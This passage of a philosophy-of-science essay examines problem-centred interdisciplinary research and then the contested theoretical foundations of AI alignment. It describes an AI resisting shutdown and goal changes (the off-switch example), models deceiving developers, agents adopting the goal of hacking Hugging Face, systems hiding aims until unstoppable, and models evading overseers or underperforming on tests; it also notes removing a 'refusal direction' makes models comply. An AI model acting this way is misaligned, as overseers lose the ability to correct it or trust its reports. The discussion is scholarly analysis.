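| Comparative morphology | Evidence on whether the ancestors had a counterpart |
| Developmental biology | The changes in the embryo that produced the structure |
| Functional morphology | How the parts worked together, and what the animal could do with them |
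| Ecology and biogeography | The conditions in which intermediate forms could survive |
| Population genetics | How the genetic changes could spread |

Biologists have to establish what changed before they can explain how it changed. Feathers lie outside the range of forms that mutations normally produce in reptiles' scales, so developmental biologists have to explain how embryos escaped the constraints that had kept scales within that range. Before evidence about ancestors changed the question, biologists assumed that feathers evolved smoothly from scales, in which case they would have needed to explain only how an existing structure was gradually modified.

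Population geneticists can explain why feathers became common once some animals had them. However, natural selection acts only on variants that already exist, so it does not explain how the first ones arose. The biologist Gerd Müller proposed one way in which a new structure could originate:

1. In the ancestor's embryo, two tissues lie too far apart to affect each other.
2. Natural selection favours some other change in the animal, which happens to bring the tissues closer together.
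3. Once they are close enough, one tissue begins to influence how the other develops.
4. As a result, the animal grows a structure that its ancestors did not have.

Selection plays a part in this sequence, but it does not favour the new structure itself until that structure exists. Brigandt concludes that developmental biology provides most of the explanation, although it would matter much less in explaining why an existing trait had spread.

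Genetics cannot replace the other disciplines either. A structure can stay the same over millions of years while the genes that produce it change, and the same gene can help build unrelated structures in different species. Researchers therefore have to follow genes, tissues and whole structures at the same time.

### What the example takes for granted

So far the agenda has helped researchers divide the work more than complete it. Brigandt wrote in 2010 that biologists had no satisfactory explanation for any of the standard examples, and in 2024 Love still thought they needed advances in several areas.

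Biologists also disagree about what a novelty is. In 1960 Ernst Mayr argued that new structures usually come from old ones that acquire a new function. He asked how selection could favour the new function while the animal still needed the old one. That question gives population genetics a much larger role, so whoever states the problem partly decides which discipline matters most.

Brigandt and Love, in *Evolutionary Novelty and the Evo-Devo Synthesis*, think researchers can make progress without settling the definition of novelty. They describe a 2009 workshop at which 22 biologists and philosophers had trouble finding a single definition but could still discuss what it would take to explain particular structures. Biologists likewise study adaptations while disputing what an adaptation is. This argument is convincing for disagreements about borderline cases, such as whether fingers are new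 if fish had something similar, but less so for the disagreement with Mayr, in which the definitions lead to different questions.

A more serious limitation is that these disciplines all share the theory that species descend from common ancestors. Without it, nobody would ask on which branch of the tree feathers appeared. The example therefore shows that a problem can coordinate disciplines whose specialised theories differ, but not that it can coordinate disciplines with no theory in common.

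The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Developmental Biology* (2015) distinguishes "theory-informed" from "theory-directed" science. Developmental biologists use plenty of theory, including theories from chemistry, but no general theory of development directs their research. Their leading textbooks instead organise the subject around groups of questions about processes such as growth and cell specialisation. The entry argues that lacking such a theory does not make the field immature, since its researchers have explained a great deal.

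Some biologists want more than this. *The Comet Cometh* reports the criticism that attempts to unify development, ecology and evolution lack a compact conceptual framework and gather many approaches around seemingly disparate problems. A set of questions can organise research only if people can see how the questions are related, and critics may reasonably doubt that these questions are related.

### Passing problems between disciplines

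Researchers can also cooperate without building a joint explanation. Thorén and Persson (2013), in *The Philosophy of Interdisciplinarity*, call it "problem-feeding" when one discipline passes a problem to another. Problem-feeding is two-way if the second discipline returns a solution that the first can use, and one-way if no solution comes back.

Their example of one-way problem-feeding starts with a 2008 article by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and colleagues. It identified parts of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, that could change drastically once warming passed a threshold. Natural scientists could identify these parts, but how societies should prevent or adapt to the changes was mainly a question for social scientists. They could study it without producing results that would alter the original research.

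In the two-way example, the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by about 5–6°C. But nobody knew whether the amount could rise that far, because the oceans might absorb any surplus. As late as 1957, estimates of how long a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air before entering the sea ranged from 16 hours to about 1,000 years.

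That year, a joint paper by the oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess pointed towards the answer. Seawater resists changes in its acidity, so most of the carbon dioxide that dissolves in it soon returns to the air. If carbon dioxide in the air rises by 10%, the ocean's needs to rise by only about 1% to restore the balance between them. The ocean's layers also take millennia to mix, so the deep water cannot quickly absorb what the surface takes in. Together, the chemistry and the oceanography implied that carbon dioxide could accumulate in the air. Climate researchers could use this result whatever other theories they held.

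Chemists had understood the relevant reactions since the 1930s, so the main thing missing was someone to connect those reactions with the movement of the oceans. Revelle was well placed to do this because he already knew a lot about both. A problem may therefore move between disciplines most easily when one person knows both of them.

Thorén and Persson argue that two-way problem-feeding does not require a theory that connects the disciplines. But the researchers who receive a solution need some reason to accept it. They may share enough standards to check it, or they may trust the people who produced it. The disciplines also need complementary methods, since there is little point in sending a problem to people who are no better equipped to solve it. Thorén and Persson follow the philosopher Todd Grantham in calling this practical unification, as opposed to the unification of theories.

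The exchange can fail because people misunderstand what they are asking for. Courts sometimes ask physicians whether an accident caused an injury. One physician complained that the courts had recently ruled for the patient every time, even when the medical evidence pointed the other way. He or she wondered why the courts still asked physicians at all. One explanation is that lawyers and scientists mean different things by "cause". Lenton and colleagues may have made a similar mistake when they called for research on tipping points in the socio-economic system. They assumed that social scientists could describe a society with the same formal tools that are used to describe an ice sheet.

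### Why the links can be temporary

Thorén and Persson hold that problem-feeding can be local and temporary because people need to coordinate only as much as a particular problem requires. The disciplines don't have to adopt common concepts, and once the solution has come back, they may have no reason to stay in contact. This makes cooperation possible even between distant disciplines that are unlikely to merge their theories. Brigandt similarly expects a discipline to form different links for different problems, and recommends only as much unity as scientists need to solve the problem at hand.

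The philosopher Charles Pence objects that scientists often pursue integration as an aim in itself, or cite it as a reason to accept an explanation. Brigandt replies that people who cite integration as a reason may want it only to solve some other problem. If Brigandt is right, a problem can bring disciplines together without giving them a reason to stay together afterwards.

But some links last. Thorén and Persson describe how, as geneticists' questions about heredity moved to biochemistry, "mutation" went from meaning a heritable change in an organism's genotype to meaning a heritable change in the sequence of bases in DNA. Biochemists could then work on the questions, and the shared vocabulary remained useful after they had answered them. A link can also last because the problem recurs. Climate scientists need estimates of future emissions, which economists supply as scenarios, and the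 results of the climate models then give economists new questions. This exchange has continued for decades, with help from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which regularly brings the results together.

A problem is more likely to hold a field together if it takes a long time to solve or keeps producing further problems. The economist Ronald Coase similarly thought that skill with a technique could let a group move into another field in the short run, but that in the long run the subject and its questions made scholars a recognisable profession.

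### Conservation biology

Conservation biologists organised their field around a practical problem, the loss of species and ecosystems. In *What Is Conservation Biology?* (1985), Michael Soulé called it a "crisis discipline" and compared its relation to ecology with that of surgery to physiology. Conservationists may have to recommend the boundaries of a reserve before the animals have been fully counted, just as surgeons may have to operate before a diagnosis is certain.

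A rule about population size shows how such a problem can connect disciplines. In a small population, animals increasingly mate with relatives. In an idealised population of N breeding animals, inbreeding rises by about 1/(2N) per generation. Animal breeders had found that their stock could usually tolerate a rise of 1%, which corresponds to N = 50. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed 50 as a short-term minimum for wild populations. To turn this number into a plan, conservationists need ecologists to work out how much land the animals require, and economists or anthropologists to find out how protecting it would affect the people who live there.

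The rule was useful because managers could act on it at once, but it was only a rough guide. In 2014 Richard Frankham and colleagues recommended at least 100 animals, partly because inbreeding does more harm in the wild than in captivity. The practical problem gave geneticists a reason to revise a rule that managers were already using.

Conservation biology has done well by the standard of institutional unity. The Society for Conservation Biology dates from 1985 and its journal from 1987, and many universities now offer degrees in the subject. But these institutions rested on more than a shared problem. Most members accepted the same evolutionary and ecological theory, and Soulé also listed values he thought they shared, including the belief that the diversity of organisms is good.

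The members later disagreed about those values. In 2012 Peter Kareiva and Michelle Marvier argued that conservationists should also aim to improve people's lives, and Soulé strongly criticised this "new conservation" the following year. The two sides could disagree about whether a project that helps farmers but saves few species has succeeded. However, *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (2019) reports a survey of more than 9,000 conservationists in 149 countries, whose views varied but did not separate neatly into rival groups.

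### Sustainability science

Sustainability science is a harder test, because it tries to connect the natural and social sciences, which have much less theory in common. Its researchers study how people can meet their needs without destroying the environment they and later generations depend on. Some of them expect shared theories to develop. Thorén and Persson describe a programme at Lund University that brought together seven disciplines in 2008 and planned to move towards shared theories over ten years. A senior researcher at another European centre did not want a new discipline, because they thought defining one would close off opportunities to work with others.

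Luís Bettencourt and Jasleen Kaur made the best-known measurement of collaboration in sustainability science in *Evolution and structure of sustainability science* (2011). They collected about 20,000 papers by some 37,000 authors, published between 1974 and 2010, and linked authors who had written a paper together. At first, most authors belonged to small, separate groups. Around 2000, a "giant component" emerged, a group containing a large share of all authors in which everyone is connected through some chain of co-authors. Bettencourt and Kaur took the change as evidence that sustainability science had become a unified field.

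The result shows that a problem-centred field can develop a large network of collaborators without first agreeing on a theory. It is weaker evidence that the problem created the network. In a simple network whose links form at random, a giant component appears once people average more than one link each. With 0.9 links per person, the largest group contains a tiny share of the network, but with 1.5 it contains about 58%. Real co-authors work in teams, so these numbers do not apply directly. But teams grew larger in most sciences during this period, which could have connected many researchers even if their ideas had become no more unified.

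The network also cannot show how many of its links cross disciplines or whether people use "sustainability" in the same sense. Two engineers who write about water pipes are as closely connected in it as an engineer and an anthropologist who study a village's water supply together. Because Bettencourt and Kaur selected papers by their use of terms like "sustainability", they could have missed relevant work that used other words and included papers that mentioned these terms only in passing.

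Thorén and Persson report that distrust between natural and social scientists sometimes still hampers collaboration in sustainability science. Schmidt (2022), in *Philosophy of Interdisciplinarity*, argues that much problem-oriented research assumes that a problem is given and has a final solution, a view Schmidt calls "solutionism". Many urgent problems, such as global environmental change, have no such solution, and science and technology helped to produce some of them. Schmidt wants researchers to examine the values and assumptions behind a problem before they try to solve it. This is good advice for the field, but researchers who follow it may have to reconsider the problem that was supposed to hold them together.

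### Does the theory have to come first?

In the 1970s the German scholars Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn described a process they called "finalization", in which outside goals come to guide how a science develops its theory. They argued that this works well only after the science has a mature theory of its basic phenomena, which challenges the idea of building a science around a practical problem. In their view, researchers without such a theory cannot tell which facts matter for the goal, so they have to rely on trial and error. Outside goals would also distract them from the questions they need to follow to build the theory. Once the theory is mature, they can extend it in whatever direction society wants.

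The American campaigns to reach the Moon and to cure cancer fit this thesis. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, and astronauts landed in 1969. The engineering was extremely difficult, but engineers could already use Newton's mechanics to calculate a spacecraft's path. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. But biologists did not yet know what turned a normal cell into a cancerous one, and the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. Money and a clear goal did not make up for the missing knowledge. Even so, cancer funding helped pay for the discovery in the 1970s that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer when altered, so pursuing the practical goal contributed to the theory required to reach it.

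The history of the steam engine is a stronger counterexample. Engineers in Cornish mines measured an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel of coal. From 1811 they regularly published figures for different engines, which let them copy the best designs. Average duty roughly tripled by the 1840s, before physicists had worked out thermodynamics, the general theory of heat and work. Böhme and colleagues could accept this as successful trial and error, but Sadi Carnot's research is harder for them to explain. In 1824 Carnot, a French engineer, asked what limits the work any engine can get from heat. In its modern form, his answer implies that an engine working between 150°C and 30°C can convert at most about 28% of the heat it takes in into work, whatever its design. His practical question led to a basic part of the theory that, according to the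 finalization thesis, should have come first.

Developmental biology also counts against the idea that a mature science must have a general theory, although its problems are mainly explanatory. More plausibly, researchers need only enough knowledge to divide the problem into parts they can work on, or at least a reliable way to tell whether they are getting closer to a solution. Cancer researchers in 1971 often lacked that knowledge, whereas the Cornish engineers could compare their engines without a theory of heat.

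### Explanations, practical goals and tests of success

Whether a problem is explanatory or practical is a separate matter from whether it has a clear test of success:

| | Clear test of success | No agreed test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory problem | How long does carbon dioxide stay in the air? | How did feathers evolve? |
| Practical problem | How can an engine raise more water with the same coal? | How can a country develop sustainably? |

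Fossils and experiments can rule out many answers to the question about feathers. But someone who thinks selection explains novelties may consider an account complete when a developmental biologist thinks it has barely begun. Researchers with a clear test can cooperate without resolving such disagreements. For example, a mine owner who wanted a better engine could compare the coal bills for engines built by two engineers with different theories of heat.

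Practical goals can also change what counts as a good answer. Toxicologists could assess a new chemical precisely through long-term animal studies, but Brigandt notes that they often use faster, less precise methods, including computer models, because people could be seriously harmed while they wait. The resulting estimate might be nearly useless to someone who wants to explain exactly how the chemical affects the liver.

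When a practical problem has no agreed test, researchers may adopt a measure that suits their methods. Brigandt gives the example of models that express the effects of climate policy as average global wealth. Suppose a rich country and a poor country have equal populations, with wealth per person of 90 and 10. A policy that changed these figures to 100 and 5 would raise the average from 50 to 52.5 but halve wealth in the poor country. An economist using that average would count the policy as progress, while an anthropologist working in the poor country would probably call it a failure.

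## Does alignment lack a shared theory?

AI alignment once had something close to a shared theory. Many early researchers pictured an advanced AI system as a rational agent that takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises this picture but reports that alignment researchers "traditionally assumed" it. Nobody seems to have surveyed the field at the time, so it is hard to say how many researchers accepted it. But much early work makes little sense without it, such as attempts to find a utility function that would be safe for a machine to maximise.

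### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Two further claims explained why such an agent might be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defined both in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A system could therefore be brilliant at planning and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral truths, a highly intelligent system might not recognise them and act on them, because it could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it needs to grasp them. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that AI systems will have strange goals, or that programmers could easily give a system the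 goal they want.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom credits the underlying idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. One example is staying in operation. Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day, has ten days left, and faces a 50% chance that its operators will switch it off after the first day. If it ignores the switch, its expected output is 100 + 0.5 × 900 = 550 paperclips. If it spends the first day disabling the switch, its expected output is 900. Disabling the switch is also the better choice for a machine that counts grains of sand or calculates digits of pi. But if the machine's goal covers only the first day, working is better, because disabling the switch would take up that whole day.

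Bostrom similarly argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. In some cases an agent might still alter its own goals, for example so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

Early alignment researchers derived much of their problem from these claims. If a system could have any goal, and almost any goal gives it a reason to resist correction, people need to get the goal right before the system becomes powerful. Similarly, biologists asked where genes are because they believed that genes exist.

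### The money pump

The theory still needed a reason to expect that advanced systems would maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, offered one with an example about pizza. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza.

1. They pay one cent to swap the mushroom slice for a pineapple slice.
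2. The seller offers an onion slice instead, at no charge, and they accept.
3. The seller offers a mushroom slice instead, again at no charge, and they accept.

They now have their original slice and one cent less, and the seller can repeat the trades. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because they would have done better by refusing every trade.

Someone who wants to avoid such losses needs preferences that don't run in a circle. They can then rank the toppings and give each a score. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s extends this to gambles. It applies to agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

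- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Suppose our customer now ranks onions first, pineapple second and mushrooms last, and would be equally happy with pineapple or a gamble with a 70% chance of onions and a 30% chance of mushrooms. If onions score 1 and mushrooms 0, pineapple must score 0.7. A coin toss between onions and mushrooms scores only 0.5, so the customer will prefer pineapple.

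Yudkowsky presented the money pump as one of a large family of "coherence theorems" that support the same conclusion. He admitted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But people probably couldn't spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much more intelligent than they are, so it would still look like a maximiser to them.

### Can an agent escape the pump?

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems people cite don't support this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with losing money. It starts from the axioms, so showing that agents who violate them will lose out requires separate arguments with their own assumptions. Gustafsson (2022) tries to give a money-pump argument for each axiom.

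Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, so they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. They might swap the egg for the album, then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up a dollar worse off than if they had kept the egg.

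They can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg for free, they would keep the album. Thornley shows that this policy never requires them to act against a preference if they know which trades are coming and their strict preferences are transitive.

Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that what is rational at each step depends only on the choices still ahead, which would rule out a policy that takes past choices into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that cases like Thornley's count against the principle. For alignment, whether the policy is rational matters less than whether a capable system could follow it, and Gustafsson's principle doesn't prevent an engineer from building one that does.

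### Does coherence imply a goal?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in 2018. If a robot does nothing but twitch, we can invent a utility function that it maximises perfectly, by giving 1 point to each movement it actually makes and 0 to any other. We can do the same for any behaviour. So even if every advanced system maximises the expected value of some utility function, that function need not depend on anything like the number of paperclips in the world, and the argument about the off switch may not apply to the system.

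Grace replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence arguments still show a pressure towards pursuing goals, even if they don't prove that every system will. Another reply is that training rules out robots that twitch, because developers reward systems for results and a system that went round in circles would score badly. The mathematician Lionel Levine suggests in *Math for AI safety* (2026) that competition may favour agents that look like maximisers, because others can exploit inconsistent ones.

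These replies are plausible, but they make the conclusion depend on empirical facts about how developers train their systems and what survives in the market, rather than on what it is to be rational.

### Preferences as a model of people

The theory also described the people AI systems are supposed to serve. If human values can be written as a utility function, aligning a machine means giving it the right one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this the "preferentist" approach and describe it as a cluster of views rather than a unified theory.

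People obviously make mistakes, so researchers usually assume that they maximise utility only roughly. In the most common model, the probability that someone chooses option c is

P(c) ∝ e^(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options have utilities of 1 and 0, the person chooses the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when it is 1, and more than 99% when it is 5.

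This model treats people's mistakes as random, but psychologists have found that many are systematic. For example, the wording of a choice can change what people choose. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that an AI system trying to learn both people's biases and their preferences can't separate the two from behaviour alone. The same choices could come from someone who pursues what they want or from someone who wants the opposite and gets every choice wrong.

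Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' more basic objection is that a preference only ranks two options. It doesn't include the reason for the ranking, so it is a poor guide to what someone would want in a new situation. Some values may also be impossible to weigh against each other. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference, but a utility function has to rank one option higher or assign both exactly the same value.

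A defender can say that every model simplifies, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact. They also accept that a utility-maximising machine might be safe if it remained uncertain about what people want. Their criticism is more damaging for a general assistant than for a system with one narrow task, such as classifying images, where people are usually willing to measure everything on one scale.

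### Goals that nobody wrote

In 2012 Bostrom thought that one way to predict a superintelligent system's behaviour would be to learn what goal its programmers had given it, if they were competent enough to give it one. Developers of large neural networks choose data and a training procedure that adjusts the network's weights until its outputs score well, but they don't write a goal into the network. Utility theory describes what an agent with a given goal will do, but not which goal, if any, a network will have after training.

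Levine points out that a network trained to obtain a reward often does not learn to pursue that reward, especially when conditions after training differ from those during it. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" fitted the training equally well, so the reward did not determine which one the agent learned.

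Researchers who wanted to predict such outcomes had to study training itself. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described reasoning from specific training processes or algorithms as the most common alternative to the utility theory. Researchers who shared this approach still disagreed. Reasoning from how networks learn, some concluded that systems may deceive their developers, and others that such deception is unlikely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that this kind of analysis may become irrelevant if engineers start to build AI systems differently, whereas the utility theory was meant to apply however people built them.

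Parts of the old theory survived the change. When developers train a language model on people's judgements of its answers, they typically assume that a reward function can represent those judgements. Researchers usually describe even the worry that a network will learn the wrong goal as a mismatch between two utility functions. But they mostly stopped using the theory to predict how AI systems will behave.

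### The comparison with cognitive science

Cognitive science's early theory, based on symbols, also described intelligence in abstract terms, with little attention to the hardware, and it was also weakened when neural networks did things it didn't explain well. In both fields a looser claim outlived the theory. Most cognitive scientists still think that minds compute, and alignment researchers still find it useful to talk about a system's goals. Levine gives the example of an incident in July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another agent had supplied it. It is hard to describe this without mentioning goals, but it doesn't follow that the agents had a consistent utility function.

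However, the human mind did not change when connectionists built their networks. The symbolic theory had been right or wrong about the mind all along, and both sides could argue over the same evidence about how children form the past tense. Alignment researchers, by contrast, were theorising about machines that did not exist yet. When engineers built a different kind of machine, their theory lost its place in the field, although nobody had shown that it was wrong about the machines it described. It could regain that place if further training makes AI agents pursue their goals more consistently.

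Newell and Simon's theory gave programmers a reason to read psychologists' transcripts and psychologists a reason to write programs. The utility theory drew on mathematics, economics and philosophy, but it gave machine learning researchers little to work on because it barely dealt with learning. Many researchers who joined alignment later probably never held the theory, so it may have declined as much because new people arrived as because existing researchers changed their minds.

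### Is alignment pre-paradigmatic?

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, in Kuhn's sense of having no agreed concepts and methods. Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematics of agents, adds in *Pre-paradigmatic* that researchers generally agree on a cluster of problems they want a paradigm for.

Alignment researchers have good reason to want a shared theory. In complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, a trained reader can tell what a new result contributes without knowing who wrote it. In alignment, readers have often had to guess this from the author's name and a few key words. Adam Shimi, the alignment researcher who makes this comparison, still warned in 2021 against settling on a single paradigm too early. Researchers might build one around a basic concept such as agency, but understanding a concept can take decades and may not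 help build a safe system. Or they might fix their assumptions about what AI systems will be like and what counts as good behaviour, and then make a lot of progress on the wrong problem.

Shimi proposed that people state their assumptions about AI systems and about good behaviour, so that several paradigms can coexist and others can see how they fit together. This is closer to Laudan's research traditions than to Kuhn's normal science. Allowing several paradigms looks justified in hindsight, since a field committed to utility theory in 2012 would have been badly prepared for language models.

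Others think that Kuhn's terms don't suit alignment. Kuhn wrote mainly about sciences like physics, whose members want to discover how the world works and may disagree about what would count as an explanation. Alignment researchers want to make AI that is good for people. On this view, they largely agree on the goal but are confused about how to reach it, so they can judge one another's work without a common framework. This depends on how far they agree on the goal and on whether they can tell if a method works, which is difficult when the method is meant for systems more capable than any that exist. Two researchers can accept the same experiment on a current model and still disagree about whether the result will hold for later ones.

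Researchers also disagree about how a field acquires a paradigm. Some want researchers to spend more time explaining their assumptions to one another. Others reply that, according to Kuhn, an approach wins acceptance by solving problems that its rivals also consider important. If they are right, a theory that predicted something surprising about trained networks would do more to unite the field than discussions about foundations would.

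### Singular learning theory

The current candidates for such a theory are mostly about neural networks. One of them, singular learning theory, addresses why training produces one solution when many others fit the data, which is the question the coin experiment raised.

The theory starts from the fact that different settings of a network's weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a network might have two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If its error is a² + b², only one setting is perfect, and about 0.008% of settings have an error of at most 0.0001. If its error is a²b², every setting in which either weight is zero is perfect, and about 5.6% of settings have an error that small. Good settings are about 700 times more common in the second network, even though both networks have two weights. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe showed how to measure this with a number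 called the learning coefficient, λ, which is lower when good settings are more common.

An ideal Bayesian learner takes both accuracy and λ into account. After n examples, it favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of roughly

n × L + λ × ln n

where L is the average error per example. Suppose that a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 20, and a complex one has L = 0.10 and λ = 50:

| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution | Favoured |
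|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 248 | 445 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 1,284 | 1,461 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 11,230 | 10,576 | Complex |

The learner prefers the less accurate solution until it has seen about 31,000 examples. This could matter for alignment if, say, telling people what they want to hear were a simpler solution than telling them the truth, and scored almost as well. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and that researchers therefore need to understand how data shapes a network's internal structure and how that structure affects its behaviour in new situations. It starts from singular learning theory.

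But nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference. Developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in whatever direction reduces the error. According to Levine, a central open question is whether singular learning theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds. The theory has a solid mathematical core and committed advocates, but most alignment researchers don't yet build on it.

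### A theory of learned features

Another candidate for a shared theory is the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. A language model seems to distinguish millions of concepts, but each of its layers has only thousands of dimensions. The hypothesis is that the network represents each concept, or "feature", as a direction, and that these directions overlap slightly.

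Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If only the first feature is active, reading along its direction gives 1. If a neighbouring feature is also active, the reading rises to 1.31, because directions 72° apart overlap by 0.31. The error is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Far more features fit in higher-dimensional spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

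The hypothesis would explain how networks hold so much knowledge, and it suggests a way to monitor and control them. Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in several chat models a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Adding that direction to the model's activations makes it refuse, and removing it makes it comply. By Bechtel's definition the direction is a representation, because the rest of the network uses it. Other cases are less clear. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each pattern of activation with only a few directions. Levine asks whether it recovers features that the model uses or merely imposes a description that people find convenient. McClelland and colleagues had the same worry about Bayesian models.

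Some version of this idea is widely used in interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, because sparse autoencoders assume it. But it is a theory of how a network stores what it has learned, and it wouldn't by itself show what the network will do with that knowledge. Levine notes that attempts to steer models by changing their activations are often unreliable.

### Learning mechanics

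The most ambitious proposal would cover all of deep learning. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, which would describe how a network's weights change during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how objects move under forces. They point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, the behavior of networks as they become infinitely wide or deep, and simple laws such as those relating a model's performance to its size. They also cite progress in separating the effects of different training settings, and similarities between networks trained for different tasks.

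Simon and colleagues have a strong reason for optimism, because researchers already know the equations that govern a network and can record every weight and every step of training. They need only find the regularities in what those equations produce. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for the brain. But Simon and colleagues also admit that theory still plays little part in everyday deep learning practice. The theory they argue for doesn't fully exist, and they expect it to describe averages and broad statistics rather than every detail. An alignment researcher may care most about a rare detail, such as a single situation in which a usually honest model lies.

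They hope the theory will be "paradigm-setting" and provide rigorous foundations for work on AI safety. They compare the theory to physics and interpretability to biology, and expect the two to support each other. If they succeed, machine learning researchers, mathematicians and physicists could all build on the same account of how networks learn. Philosophers and economists who work on alignment could accept that account too, but it wouldn't help them decide how a system should treat someone torn between political freedom and material security.

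## Do alignment researchers share one problem?

Alignment researchers define their problem in different ways, although the usual description of their field assumes they share one. They could share a problem without sharing a theory, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that "alignment" has many definitions, some of them incompatible. A common one requires a system's goals, values and behaviour to match what its makers or operators intend. Since scientists know little about what goals or values current systems have, if any, most research concerns behaviour alone.

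Researchers are also vague about what the system should match. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) reports that they often use "instructions", "intentions", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably. These can differ even in simple cases. If a traveller asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight to a wedding, and that flight lands a day late, booking it follows the traveller's instruction but not their intention to attend the wedding.

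*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 computational linguistics papers about making AI behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators read the titles and abstracts and labelled what each paper wanted the system to be, such as safe or unbiased. The most common label was "underspecified". Some of these papers may have stated their target after the abstract, but many of their authors apparently expected readers to know what alignment meant.

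### What is aligned, and to what?

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that anyone who uses the word has to answer two questions: what do they want to align, and what do they want to align it with? They describe three common pairs of answers, which they call ideals:

| Ideal | What people want to align | What it should match | A typical failure |
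|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | A chatbot ignores its instructions |
| Social judiciousness | Systems in use, together with their social setting | A moral or social standard | A system spreads misinformation |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable future system is trying to bring about | Aims that don't lead to a takeover | A system hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

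A system can succeed by one ideal and fail by another. Suppose a company builds a recommender system to maximise clicks, and the system does this by showing people videos that make them angrier. It is reliable, because it does what its developers wanted, and it has no plans to seize control. But it isn't socially judicious, because it makes society more polarised.

According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among people worried about takeover, many of whom pictured advanced AI as an agent that maximises expected utility. Academics and companies then adopted the phrase for other purposes. In 2022, for example, OpenAI researchers wrote that language models were not aligned with their users because the models could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. People could therefore join the field, or at least use its name, without sharing the original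 concern about takeover.

### The hallucination example

Different definitions need not cause any trouble if they lead to the same research. Jha and colleagues make the stronger claim that a change to a system can serve one ideal and harm another. Their main example concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone concerned with social judiciousness sees that language models repeat and invent falsehoods, which people may believe and pass on.
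2. This person supports research to reduce hallucinations, and counts a model that hallucinates less as better aligned.
3. Someone concerned with takeover expects the danger to come from highly competent systems with the wrong aims.
4. Reducing hallucinations makes a model more competent. It may also help the model to understand its own situation, such as whether developers are testing it.
5. A model with the wrong aims could use this understanding to evade its overseers, or to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities.
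6. So unless researchers add safeguards, the change that the first person welcomes makes the model more dangerous in the eyes of the second.

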